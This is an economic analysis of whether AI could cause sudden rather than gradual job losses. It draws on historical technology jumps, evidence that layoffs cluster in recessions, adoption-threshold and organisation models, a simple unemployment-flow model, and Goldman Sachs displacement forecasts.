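AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) gives a rough idea of how common jumps are in the history of technology. It covers 38 trends, including bridge spans, the price of books and the power of explosives.

The group measured each jump by how many years early it came. Suppose a quantity stands at 600, has been growing by 2 a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate instead of five, so the jump is 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least 10 years and called those of 100 years or more large. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point.

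By this measure, 20 of the 38 trends had at least one jump. In all, 63 events produced 88 jumps, but only ten events produced one that was both large and robust. These included the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic and nuclear weapons. The average trend had about one large, robust jump per thousand years, yet such jumps made up 14% of the progress in the trends. AI Impacts picked trends in which it expected to find jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

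The causes of these jumps varied. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, notes that nuclear weapons drew on newly discovered physics and had a budget of around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a giant ship was a good idea. Its owners never filled the holds, and it ran at a loss for years. The first planes and missiles to cross the Atlantic beat the existing speed records for the crossing by a wide margin because both technologies had been improving for years before they had the range. Jumps of this kind are threshold effects.

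Many of these jumps were in a single feature of a product. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, which was far faster than a ship, but a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons raised explosive power per kilogram by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, but did not clearly make explosions cheaper. Trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. Employment depends more on the cost of getting usable work done than on any one feature of an AI model, and the search suggests that such broad measures jump less often.

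Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the assumed path. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing linearly or exponentially. But British warships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, and relative to that curve the *Great Eastern* was 11 or 13 years ahead.

The search included two AI trends: the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012 by a margin many researchers regard as a breakthrough. Neither trend had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress. But a ten-year cutoff is too demanding for a field that moves this fast. On METR's trend, in which the time horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply the time horizon by more than 100,000, so a model could transform an occupation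 without coming near the cutoff.

In 15 of the trends in the search, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. For instance, the record temperature at which materials conduct electricity without resistance had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, but after a jump in 1987 it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions, since nobody built anything taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid for nearly four thousand years. If the pattern holds, a government that sees a jump should prepare for faster change afterwards, not for another flat stretch.

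### Crashing waves or a rising tide

The MIT study by Mertens and colleagues, revised in July 2026, is the most direct test of whether AI's ability to do paid work arrives in steps. The answer depends on how quickly AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it falls steeply, AI nearly always succeeds at short tasks and nearly always fails at long ones, so each better model becomes able to do a whole range of longer tasks at once, a pattern called "crashing waves". A gentler fall produces a "rising tide", in which AI improves gradually across tasks of many lengths.

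The researchers started from the US Labor Department's catalogue of 18,786 work tasks. They used GPT-4 to pick out the 11,768 on which a language model might save at least 10% of a worker's time, and GPT-5 to write short, realistic examples of them. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks. For each example, five models from a pool of 41 released between June 2023 and August 2025 each wrote an answer. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation scored the answers from 1 to 9, without knowing that AI had written them. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the answer without edits.

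Across 60,845 ratings, 60% of answers reached that standard. About half were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better. The researchers then fitted a logistic curve:

log-odds of acceptance = α + β × log₁₀(task length)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure, and β is the change in log-odds when a task becomes ten times as long. Their estimate of β is −0.27, so an acceptance rate of 60% would fall to about 53% on tasks ten times as long. They estimate β at −1.08 in METR's 2025 data, which would lower the rate from 60% to 34%.

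The slope determines how much a longer time horizon raises the success rate. On the MIT tasks, the task length at which the best models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, or grew about 22-fold a year. Because the curve is so flat, that growth raises acceptance by only about 9 points a year, starting from 60%. With METR's slope, it would raise acceptance to 86% in one year. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates, which rose by 8 to 10 points a year. Separate estimates for each quarter fit a steady trend reasonably well, although the first reasoning models arrived during that period.

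To project success rates to 2030, the researchers extended the trend in log-odds, so the rates flatten as they approach 100%. They projected 88% for the longest tasks and 97% for the shortest. For work better than an average human's, the projected rates range from 78% to 91%. The researchers regard these figures as an upper bound, because the projection assumes progress continues at its recent pace even though adding computing power is becoming more expensive.

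The MIT researchers also tested several explanations for the gap with METR. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks barely changes METR's slope, which becomes −0.99. Workers' estimates of task length would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to account for the gap. The researchers think the most likely reason is that the tasks differ. METR's agents work through problems with checkable answers, whereas the models in the MIT study wrote a single answer of up to 700 words to each prompt, which contained all the information they needed.

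That design probably flattens the curve. A person doing a three-day task spends much of the time finding the right files, asking colleagues and fixing earlier mistakes, and a self-contained prompt removes most of that work. Any guesswork by the raters would also flatten the curve, because guesses don't depend on task length. Mertens and colleagues point out that the word limit should have made the curve steeper, by hurting answers to the longest tasks most, and that 84% of answers were under 600 words. The study is strong evidence of a rising tide in written work with complete instructions, but weak evidence about long projects that an AI agent has to carry out by itself.

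The study also can't rule out jumps in narrow lines of work. An average over thousands of tasks stays smooth even if each task goes from failure to success suddenly, as long as they do so at different times. When the researchers compared 22 broad groups of occupations, newer models brought similar gains in nearly all of them, which makes a sudden jump across a whole group less likely. But a group such as office and administrative support contains many different jobs, and a bookkeeper's work could change faster than the group's average.

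Gradual gains in AI capability also don't guarantee gradual job losses. The study leaves out the cost of using AI, legal obstacles and whether firms adopt it. Even if all of these changed gradually, something else could still lead many firms to cut staff in the same year.

### Why job losses cluster in recessions

Recessions are the best-documented source of stepwise job loss. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu studied routine jobs, such as assembly and filing, in which workers follow set procedures that machines can copy. They found that 88% of the loss of these jobs in the United States since the mid-1980s fell within a twelve-month window of a recession. After the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2007–09, output recovered but employment was slow to return, and the shortfall was in these same occupations.

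Economists have several explanations for why firms might wait for a downturn to reorganise. Reorganising disrupts production, and the disruption costs less when there are few orders to fill. Managers shift their attention from growth to efficiency, and older, less productive firms close and leave the market to newer ones. All three would apply to AI, because many firms have already bought it without reorganising around it.

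The clustering of routine job losses in recessions doesn't by itself prove that firms automate more in recessions. Suppose machines eliminate 1% of routine jobs every year. Ordinary growth adds back 1% in each of eight good years, and weak demand removes another 4% in each of two bad ones. Routine employment is flat for eight years and falls by 5% in each of the other two. The entire net loss comes in the recession, even though the pace of automation never changes.

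Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, offer better evidence by comparing employers in cities that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with those in cities it hit less. They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. The share of advertisements asking for education and experience rose about 5 percentage points more in the hard-hit cities. Most of that difference remained at the end of 2015, when most measures of the local job market had recovered. Firms in the hard-hit cities also bought more personal computers, and those that invested most were more likely to raise their requirements. This looks like a lasting change in how they worked, which the arithmetic of good and bad years can't explain.

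Employers may also raise their requirements because many qualified people are out of work. That probably explains some of the change, perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the national rise in requirements between 2007 and 2010. It is a less convincing explanation for requirements that stayed high after the surplus of workers had gone. The data cover job advertisements, not hires, and there are none for 2008 and 2009, so they can't show exactly when firms changed course.

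Evidence from other countries provides a stronger objection. *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2017) covers 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011. Output recovered more slowly after recent recessions, but employment did not. Employment also recovered no more slowly in industries with more routine work or more exposure to robots than in others. If recessions generally sped up automation, there should be some sign of it in other rich countries. American employers can dismiss staff more easily than most, which might explain the difference, but the American record would then be a poor guide for governments elsewhere.

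Even within the United States, the pattern differed for the kind of work AI now does. Hershbein and Kahn found that factory workers and machine operators in hard-hit cities lost jobs that did not come back, but clerical, administrative and sales jobs there did not decline relative to other cities. Employers asked for more skill in these jobs, and pay rose modestly. That could change if AI can also do the more demanding work that clerks took on after 2009.

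The 2020 pandemic recession might have been another test. *Forced Automation by COVID-19*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, found that the pandemic displaced more workers in jobs that machines could do than in other jobs. It predicted that most of the losses would be temporary. The same analysis of the 2007–09 recession, however, suggested that such losses could become permanent during the recovery.

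### If AI capability builds up before a downturn

In *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, Cheng and Schaal (2026) apply this history to AI and warn that displacement could be sudden. They write that up to 90% of automation-related job losses happen in the first year of recessions. This claim is stronger than Jaimovich and Siu's result, which uses a wider window and counts all routine job losses, whatever their cause.

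The underlying argument also holds with a lower figure. Suppose that each year AI makes another 0.5% of a country's jobs unnecessary. In good years firms cut 0.2% and keep the other 0.3%, because they are busy or want to avoid layoffs. After six good years the backlog is 1.8%. If a recession in the seventh year leads firms to clear the backlog along with that year's 0.5%, they cut 2.3% of jobs in one year, more than eleven times as many as the year before. If the recession had come in the third year, they would have cut 1.1%.

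The size of this kind of step is partly predictable, unlike the size of jumps in the random model, because it depends on how much has built up. A government could therefore estimate the damage in advance, but the timing is much harder to predict. Four recessions began in the United States between 1990 and 2020, about ten years apart on average. If recessions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of one beginning within any three years is about 26%.

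The timing also makes the losses harder to absorb. *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?*, the Upjohn Institute's summary of Hershbein and Kahn's research, raises the concern that many workers find their skills have lost value at the same time. If the same change came gradually, fewer workers would need retraining in any one year. In a recession, these workers would also be looking for work when few employers are hiring.

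Nobody has measured whether such a backlog exists for AI. Nine in ten executives told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had made no difference to employment. They may be keeping staff whom AI could already replace, or AI may not yet be able to replace them. A recession would set off a large wave of AI layoffs only in the first case. Surveys could help distinguish the two cases by asking managers which jobs they would leave unfilled if sales fell by a tenth.

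## Thresholds: how gradual progress can cause sudden job loss

Like a recession, a steadily falling AI price can turn slow progress into sudden job loss. For example, a firm that pays a clerk $40 for a task hands it to AI once AI's price drops from $44 to $39.60. How sudden the loss is for a whole country depends largely on how much its firms differ from one another.

### The size at which a machine pays

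Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, asked which visual tasks US firms could profitably give to computer vision. Their example is a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year. Checking whether ingredients have gone off is about 6% of a baker's work, so a camera system that did it would save about $14,000 a year. They estimate that even a bare-bones system costs $165,000 to set up and about $123,000 a year to maintain.

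The system costs about the same for five bakers as for fifty, while the savings grow with every baker. The smallest firm for which it pays therefore has

n* = C / s

workers, where C is the lifetime cost of the system and s is the saving per worker over the same period. Over five years, discounting future sums at 5% a year, the bare-bones system costs about $723,000 and saves about $13,100 per baker, so a firm needs at least 56 bakers. A custom-built system, at about $1.8 million up front and $243,000 a year, needs about 220, before the cost of data and computing.

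Suppose C halves every year, so n* halves too. The table shows two imaginary countries in which the median firm has 50 workers doing the task. About two-thirds of firms have between 12 and 200 such workers in the country with varied firms, and between 42 and 59 in the country with similar firms.

| Year | Smallest firm for which AI pays | Adoption, varied firms | Adoption, similar firms |
|---|---|---|---|
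| 1 | 800 workers | 2% | 0% |
| 2 | 400 | 7% | 0% |
| 3 | 200 | 16% | 0% |
| 4 | 100 | 31% | 0% |
| 5 | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 25 | 69% | 100% |
| 7 | 13 | 84% | 100% |
| 8 | 6 | 93% | 100% |

Adoption follows an S-curve among the varied firms, even without contagion, and jumps among the similar firms. If firm sizes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, adoption takes about 2.56 × σ/g years to go from 10% to 90%, where σ is the standard deviation of firm size in doublings and g is the number of times the cost halves each year. If the cost halves once a year, this takes about five years for the varied firms (σ = 2) and eight months for the similar ones (σ = 0.25).

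### Reapers in the Midwest and Ontario

Paul David, the economist who studied factory electrification, used this kind of threshold to explain why American farmers took so long to buy mechanical reapers, which cut grain. Obed Hussey patented one in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834. The McCormicks sold 29 machines in 1843 and more than 5,000 in 1859 (Rhodes, 2016, *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*). The traditional explanation for the surge was the Crimean War, which cut Russian grain exports and raised wheat prices.

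David argued in the 1960s that most farms had been too small for a reaper to pay for itself. Railway building raised Midwestern wages relative to the price of a reaper, which lowered the acreage at which the machine paid for itself, while farms were growing. He estimated that this threshold was about 21 acres above the average farm's grain acreage in 1849–53 and only about 5 acres above it over the next four years.

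Average farm size can't show how many farms have passed the threshold. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, therefore used the distribution of farm sizes in Ontario, where reapers spread about a decade later than in the United States. His estimates of the number of reapers followed the actual path, and variation in farm size accounted for its S-shape. He also found a "critical region" where changes in prices or farm size had a much larger effect, though similar changes had made little difference before. In the table above, that region is around year 5, when the threshold passes through the most common firm sizes.

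This is encouraging for forecasters, who can measure farm sizes and machine prices before sales boom. But in the 1970s the economist Alan Olmstead raised two objections to David's account. Farmers often shared a reaper, so adoption depended on the total acreage it cut, not the size of its owner's farm. The machines also improved greatly after the crude, unreliable models of the 1830s. Pomfret, too, credited better designs more than price changes, the reverse of David's ranking. Both objections apply to AI, which firms can rent and which improves much faster than reapers did.

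### Renting instead of building

Svanberg and colleagues estimated how much more work would be worth automating if firms shared AI systems. They identified 420 visual tasks in the US Labor Department's catalogue of occupations, asked people familiar with the work how accurate an automated replacement would have to be, and estimated the cost of building it. If each firm built its own system, automation would be cost-effective for tasks that account for only 23% of the wages paid for this work. If a single system could do a given task for the entire economy, that share would rise to 88%, with no improvement in the technology.

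*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a lower estimate for individual firms, about 11%, but that estimate also rises sharply when one system serves many users.

Svanberg and colleagues expected job losses to be gradual. Some tasks justify a system costing over $100 million, while others don't justify one costing $1,000, so costs have to fall exponentially for the automated share to rise in a straight line. If costs halved every year and firms automated each task as soon as doing so saved money, 6% to 8% of the pay for visual tasks would disappear annually in the peak years. By comparison, US private employers eliminated about 11% of all jobs each year between 2017 and 2019 while creating slightly more. Svanberg and colleagues also expected the sharing of systems between firms to spread slowly, because suppliers have to win over firms one at a time and many firms won't hand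 over their data.

These estimates are for custom-built systems at 2022 and 2023 prices. A firm that subscribes to a general-purpose model pays little up front, although it still has to connect the model to its own records and check the results. As these fixed costs fall, firm size matters less, leaving differences in wages and in the cost of mistakes. Wages vary much less than firm sizes do. If firms differed only in wages, with a standard deviation of half a doubling, and costs halved every year, adoption would go from 10% to 90% in about 15 months instead of five years. Size still seemed to matter in October 2026, when large US firms were much more likely than small ones to use AI.

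### Waiting for other firms

Some managers may care less about the cost of AI than about what other firms are doing. A law firm might not want to be the first or the last to draft contracts with AI. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled choices like this by giving each person a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will.

His example is a crowd of 100 people who might riot. One person has a threshold of 0 and will riot whatever the others do. Another has a threshold of 1 and will riot once one other person does, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person starts, the second joins, then the third, until all 100 are rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would riot alone, because nobody else would join a single rioter. An observer might conclude that the two crowds had very different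 characters, although 99 of their 100 members are identical.

More generally, the riot stops growing when everyone whose threshold has been met has already joined. Suppose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 12, the riot stops at about four people. If the standard deviation is 13, the riot spreads to all 100, because a few more people have very low thresholds and their joining brings in others. When firms respond to each other in this way, more variation between them can therefore make adoption more sudden, whereas with cost thresholds it makes adoption smoother.

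Under ordinary contagion, a firm may adopt AI after contact with a single user, so AI keeps spreading until nearly every firm that could adopt it has. With imitation thresholds, adoption can stay close to zero for years and then rise because a few firms changed their minds. Forecasting that rise would require knowing the firms' thresholds, but the Census Bureau asks firms whether they use AI, not how many competitors would have to use it before they did. Even a perfect record of past adoption would not reveal the thresholds, since both of Granovetter's crowds start with one rioter.

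### The last task in a job

Many jobs need every one of their tasks done. If software handles the bookings, the phone and the post, a receptionist who works alone is still needed to let visitors in. Unless somebody else can take over that task, automating the other three saves the employer nothing on wages, and the job disappears only when the fourth is automated too.

Where firms can pool the remaining work, the outcome depends on demand. Suppose AI does a share a of the work on each unit of a product at no cost, and the price falls in line with the labour still needed, 1 − a. Let ε be the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Sales are then multiplied by (1 − a)^(−ε) and the labour per unit by (1 − a), so

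employment = (1 − a)^(1−ε)

as a share of its original level.

| Share of the work AI does | Weak demand response (ε = 0.5) | Proportional response (ε = 1) | Strong response (ε = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 71% | 100% | 141% |
| 80% | 45% | 100% | 224% |
| 90% | 32% | 100% | 316% |
| 99% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a weak response, jobs decline from the start. With a proportional one, employment doesn't change until AI can do everything, and then falls to zero. With a strong one, the occupation grows until shortly before it disappears. No real market would expand tenfold this neatly, but the example shows why growing employment in an occupation is poor evidence that its jobs are safe.

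Whole jobs still appear to be much harder for AI than their separate parts. Imas and colleagues cite tests in banking, consulting, law and medicine by Mercor, a company that recruits experts to evaluate AI. Models scored 67% on self-contained tasks in a 2025 test and 24% on multi-step work in a 2026 test.

### Whether human work has an upper limit

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, apply the bottleneck idea to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can.) They divide all work into tiny tasks and rank them by complexity, meaning the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity frontier that rises exponentially, much as computing power has.

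Let Φ be the share of tasks below the frontier, K the amount of capital (machines, computers and buildings) and L the amount of labour. While labour is scarce, each automated task gets k = K/Φ units of capital and each human task gets ℓ = L/(1 − Φ) units of labour. With the general level of technology set to 1, output Y and the wage w are

Y = [Φ × k^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − Φ) × ℓ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

w = (Y/ℓ)^(1/σ)

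Here σ measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Korinek and Suh assume it is below 1, which makes tasks complements. In one of their examples, σ is 0.2 and there is ten times as much capital as labour. Their formulas give the following wages.

| Share of tasks automated | Wage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 82% | 6.8 |
| 85% | 6.0 |
| 88% | 3.4 |
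| 90% | 1.6 |
| 91% and above | 1.0 |

Wages rise at first because machines produce plenty of everything else, which makes the tasks only people can do more valuable. But each advance also pushes workers into a smaller set of tasks. When about 91% of tasks are automated, each remaining human task gets as much labour as each automated task gets capital, and a unit of labour is worth no more than a unit of capital. If the automated share rose by one percentage point a year, wages would grow for 82 years and then fall by 85% in about nine years.

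The example holds capital fixed. In the full model, automation makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital raises wages, so the outcome depends partly on whether investment keeps up with automation. It also depends on whether there is a limit to how complex the tasks people do can be. If there is, perhaps because the brain can do only so much computing, the automation frontier eventually reaches it and wages collapse. If there are always enough harder tasks left, wages can rise forever.

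Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, without end | Rise indefinitely |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the last task is automated |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail left over | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

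In both AGI scenarios, the share of tasks left to people falls in a straight line to zero, so even linear automation can produce a sudden drop in wages. Under the assumed parameter values, wages keep rising in the long run if the remaining human tasks shrink by less than 18% a year.

The result also depends on other assumptions. If the business-as-usual scenario includes an input that nobody can make more of, such as minerals, wages peak after about ten years, even though some tasks always remain for people.

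The model doesn't directly predict unemployment, because its wages fall until everyone has work. In a real economy, part of the wage collapse would show up as lost jobs because of minimum wages, benefits, and people who would rather stop working than accept very low pay.

### Competence and coordination

Imas and colleagues look for the threshold in how firms are organised. They distinguish competence, which is how well a person or AI does the work itself, from coordination, which is how well they work with others. In their numerical example, a firm's output per worker is

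competence × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1 + m)^(c−1)

where m is the number of workers, human or AI, and c is their average coordination. The middle factor is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last factor is the cost of keeping everyone in step, which keeps growing if c is below 1. Output per worker is therefore highest at a size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1. At a coordination of 0.75, the best size is 6 workers. At 0.9 it is between 16 and 17, and at 0.99 it is 174. Above 1, there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

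Competence depends on the firm's weakest skill. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the reverse scores. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. An AI that scores 4 in both skills beats each of them on an individual test but can still lose to their team.

In one example, AI has exactly those skills and only its coordination improves. People and AI each cost at least 1 per worker, and human teams have a coordination level of 0.75. The outputs in the table come from the formula, with each firm at its best size.

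| AI's coordination | Output per AI agent | Output per person in a human team | Coders and writers employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.84 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 12 |
| 0.86 | 14.1 | 13.8 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 15.6 | 13.8 | 0 |

In the model, AI's output rises smoothly, but all twelve people lose their jobs when AI's coordination passes about 0.85, because firms made up only of AI then become cheaper than firms that employ people. This happens well before coordination reaches 1, so the model's mass displacement doesn't require giant AI firms.

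In another example, coordination stays at 0.96 and AI's skills rise from 3 to 3.4. People and AI work in the same firm, which cuts its coders and writers continuously from 4.58 to zero (the model allows fractions of a worker). This decline is gradual only in the sense that it has no jump. The last coder or writer leaves when AI's skills reach about 3.3, an improvement of just 10%.

Proposition 5 in the paper gives the general rule for an economy with one type of worker. It looks at the most that a firm can produce per worker for each possible mix of people and AI. If a mix does better than the average of its parts, people and AI share firms, and employment changes continuously as AI improves. If a mix does worse, firms are either all human or all AI. Everyone then has a job as long as

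output per AI agent / cost of an AI agent < output per person / lowest acceptable wage

and nobody does once the inequality reverses. Improving coordination can also move an economy from the first case to the second, producing a slow rise in unemployment followed by a spike.

Pay falls before the sudden job loss, so it may be a warning sign. While AI-only firms are operating, the human wage in the model equals the cost of an AI agent multiplied by the ratio of human to AI output. In the example, as AI's coordination rises from 0.80 to 0.84, the wage falls from 1.13 to 1.03 while employment stays at twelve.

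Imas and colleagues cite measurements by Ord (2026) as evidence that AI agents still coordinate poorly. The measurements imply that doubling the number of agents on a task multiplies output by only about 1.4 to 1.6. They think this understates the value of AI teams, because teams also finish sooner. Since most benchmarks test one AI system at a time, a gain in coordination too small to show up on any of them could change an economy that is close to the threshold. Imas and colleagues recommend measuring how output grows as identical copies of a model are added.

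They also see evidence that fits their account in online freelance markets, where jobs and earnings fell after AI tools arrived. Freelancers usually work alone, so they lack the advantage of a team with complementary skills.

### Objections to a sudden collapse

These are all model results, not forecasts. Korinek and Suh chose their dates of 5 and 20 years from a range the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. The coordination scores in the organisation model aren't based on a real workforce, so its threshold of 0.85 can't be converted into a year.

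The models also leave out ways people find other work. In *The Human-AI Substitution Principle*, a task that goes to AI stays with AI as long as its costs don't rise and switching is cheap, so any recovery in jobs has to come from new tasks. New tasks have appeared before. Rhodes notes, for instance, that farm workers displaced by machines moved to factories.

Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs mostly require new combinations of old abilities. Writing instructions for a chatbot is a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing it down, reading the answer and judging it. If AI can already do those things, it can do the new job too. This is a good argument against expecting new tasks to appear indefinitely, but it is weaker for work that customers want a person to do. In their own model, enough jobs reserved for people, such as judges and priests, can keep wages growing even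 when machines could do everything.

Growing demand protects jobs as long as some of the work still needs people. In the elasticity table, though, stronger demand also means more people work in the occupation when its last task is automated. The sudden job loss therefore comes later and is larger, unless part of the job always needs people.

Regulation could reduce or delay sudden job loss. If the law required people to do at least a fifth of some kind of work, the cheapest legal choice after the threshold would be to have AI do the other 80%, so fewer jobs would be lost at once. A complete ban on AI in a licensed profession would prevent the sudden loss while the ban lasted. But if AI's cost had meanwhile fallen far below the profession's wages, repealing the ban could cause all the delayed job losses at once.

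The best-supported objection is that firms reorganise slowly. Svanberg and colleagues point to company inertia and resistance from workers, and the history of factory electrification supports them. Suppose every firm in an industry decided to switch in the same month, and their changes took from one to five years. The job losses would be spread over four years, with about a quarter in each. That is still fast for the workers, but a government would see the first losses before most of the others had happened.

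Firms that are slow to adopt AI protect jobs less if new, AI-only competitors can take their customers, as happens in the organisation model. Imas and colleagues name several things that would probably limit the new firms in practice, including regulation, competition among AI suppliers, capacity shortages and rigid supply contracts.

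## How the path of adoption turns into unemployment

Even if the same number of people eventually lose their jobs to AI, unemployment will peak much higher if firms switch together than if they switch over many years, because most displaced workers find other work after a while. When the losses come slowly, many of the people displaced in one year have new jobs before the next year's group loses theirs, whereas almost everyone is looking for work at once if the losses all come in one season.

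### One inflow and one outflow

Let u be the extra unemployment that AI causes, as a percentage of the workforce. Then

du/dt = f(t) − u/D

where f(t) is the share of jobs displaced per year at time t and D is the average number of years a displaced worker stays out of work. The f term adds newly displaced people. The u/D term removes those who find jobs, and it removes them twice as fast if the average spell lasts six months instead of a year. If f stays constant, u rises until the two terms cancel out, which happens at u = f × D.

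Suppose AI displaces 7% of jobs in total and D is one year. If the losses come evenly over ten years, f is 0.7% a year and extra unemployment levels off at 0.7 points. If they fall evenly within a shorter burst of τ years, it peaks at

total loss × (D/τ) × (1 − e^(−τ/D))

On an S-curve of steepness k, the yearly loss peaks at the total loss × k/4. Unemployment peaks a little later, at a slightly lower level than the yearly loss. The S-curve rows below come from solving the equation numerically.

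| Path of the 7% loss | Fastest loss of jobs, per year | Peak extra unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 0.7% | 0.7 points |
| S-curve, 10% to 90% in ten years | 0.8% | 0.7 points |
| S-curve, 10% to 90% in five years | 1.5% | 1.4 points |
| Half of it within one year | 3.5% | 2.2 points |
| All of it within six months | 14% | 5.5 points |

The fourth row counts only the half that falls in the bad year. If the other half were spread evenly over the nine years around it, the peak would be about 2.4 points. All the rows are based on the assumptions that every displaced worker spends some time unemployed, that nobody gives up looking for work, that D stays at one year however many people are searching, and that the rest of the economy carries on as before.

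A small loss of jobs can raise unemployment more than a much larger one if it happens faster. Losing 14% of jobs evenly over ten years raises unemployment by 1.4 points, the same as losing 7% on the five-year S-curve. Losing 3% within six months raises it by 2.4 points.

A D of one year is roughly in line with American data. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Labor Department survey of people who, between 2023 and 2025, lost a job they had held for at least three years. By January 2026, 72.9% of those aged 25 to 54 were working again, as were 57.3% of those aged 55 to 64. If the losses came evenly over the three years, the model reproduces these figures with a D of about ten months for the younger group and a year and a half for the older one. Some of the older people not working had probably retired, so a year and a half may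 be too high.

A longer D matters most on slow paths. One extra month out of work raises the peak by 8% if the losses are spread over ten years, but by only 2% if they all come within six months, because most of the unemployed at the peak have only just lost their jobs.

### What the model leaves out

In this model, the total time people spend out of work is the total loss multiplied by D, or 0.07 years per worker in the example, whatever the path. Faster displacement raises peak unemployment but shortens the episode. Speed therefore does lasting damage only if D rises when many people are looking for work at once, or if a high peak does some other lasting harm.

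In Levy Yeyati's model, more displaced workers give up for good when the retraining queue is long. Retrained workers also compete for the remaining jobs and push pay down, which discourages those still in the queue.

A sharp peak in unemployment may cause further job losses, because unemployed people spend less and other firms then lay off staff whose jobs had nothing to do with AI. The simple model omits this effect, so its figure of 5.5 points for the fastest path could be much too low.

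### Goldman Sachs's forecasts

The best-known forecast of this kind, from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, is close to the first row of the table. The bank's *How Will AI Affect the Global Workforce?* (2025) estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by about 15% once firms had fully adopted it, and would displace 6% to 7% of American workers along the way, or 3% to 14% under other assumptions. Its *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026) put the transition at about ten years and forecast a 0.6-point rise in unemployment. Displacing 6.5% of workers over ten years means a loss of 0.65% a year, and dividing 0.6 points by that rate implies a D of about 11 months.

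The unemployment forecast rests on a historical rule. When technology has raised productivity growth by one percentage point, unemployment has typically risen by 0.3 points, and the effect has disappeared within two years. A 15% gain spread over ten years is about 1.5 points a year, which implies a rise in unemployment of 0.45 points, close to the half-point rise the bank forecast in 2025. As in u = f × D, the rise is proportional to the speed of the change. If the same gain came in five years, unemployment would rise by 0.9 points, and if it came in three, by 1.5. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads the bank's global economics team, warned in March 2026 that the effects would be "much larger" if adoption were more front-loaded.

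In June 2026, Goldman Sachs raised its displacement estimate to over 9%, or about 15 million workers over a decade, according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Will Eliminate 15 Million US Jobs* (2026). Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* reports that the estimate uses a second historical rule, that a 1% productivity gain from technology raises job destruction by about half a percentage point over the next two years. At that ratio, a 15% productivity gain gives 7.5%, so the 9% must rest on a ratio nearer 0.6. Briggs still expected unemployment to rise by less than one point if the losses came over ten years. The peaks in the table grow in proportion to total displacement, so with 9% displaced, unemployment rises by at most 0.9 points if the losses are spread evenly, which is consistent with his estimate. The peak is 2.8 points if half the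 jobs are lost in one year and 7.1 if all of them are lost in six months.

The bank repeated the estimate in October 2026 as "up to 9%" and added that slower hiring would lower employment by another 3%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, points out that Briggs first described the 15 million as workers who would be "reallocated to new positions". Workers who move straight to new jobs never enter the model's unemployment pool, so peak unemployment depends on how many of the 9% do that.

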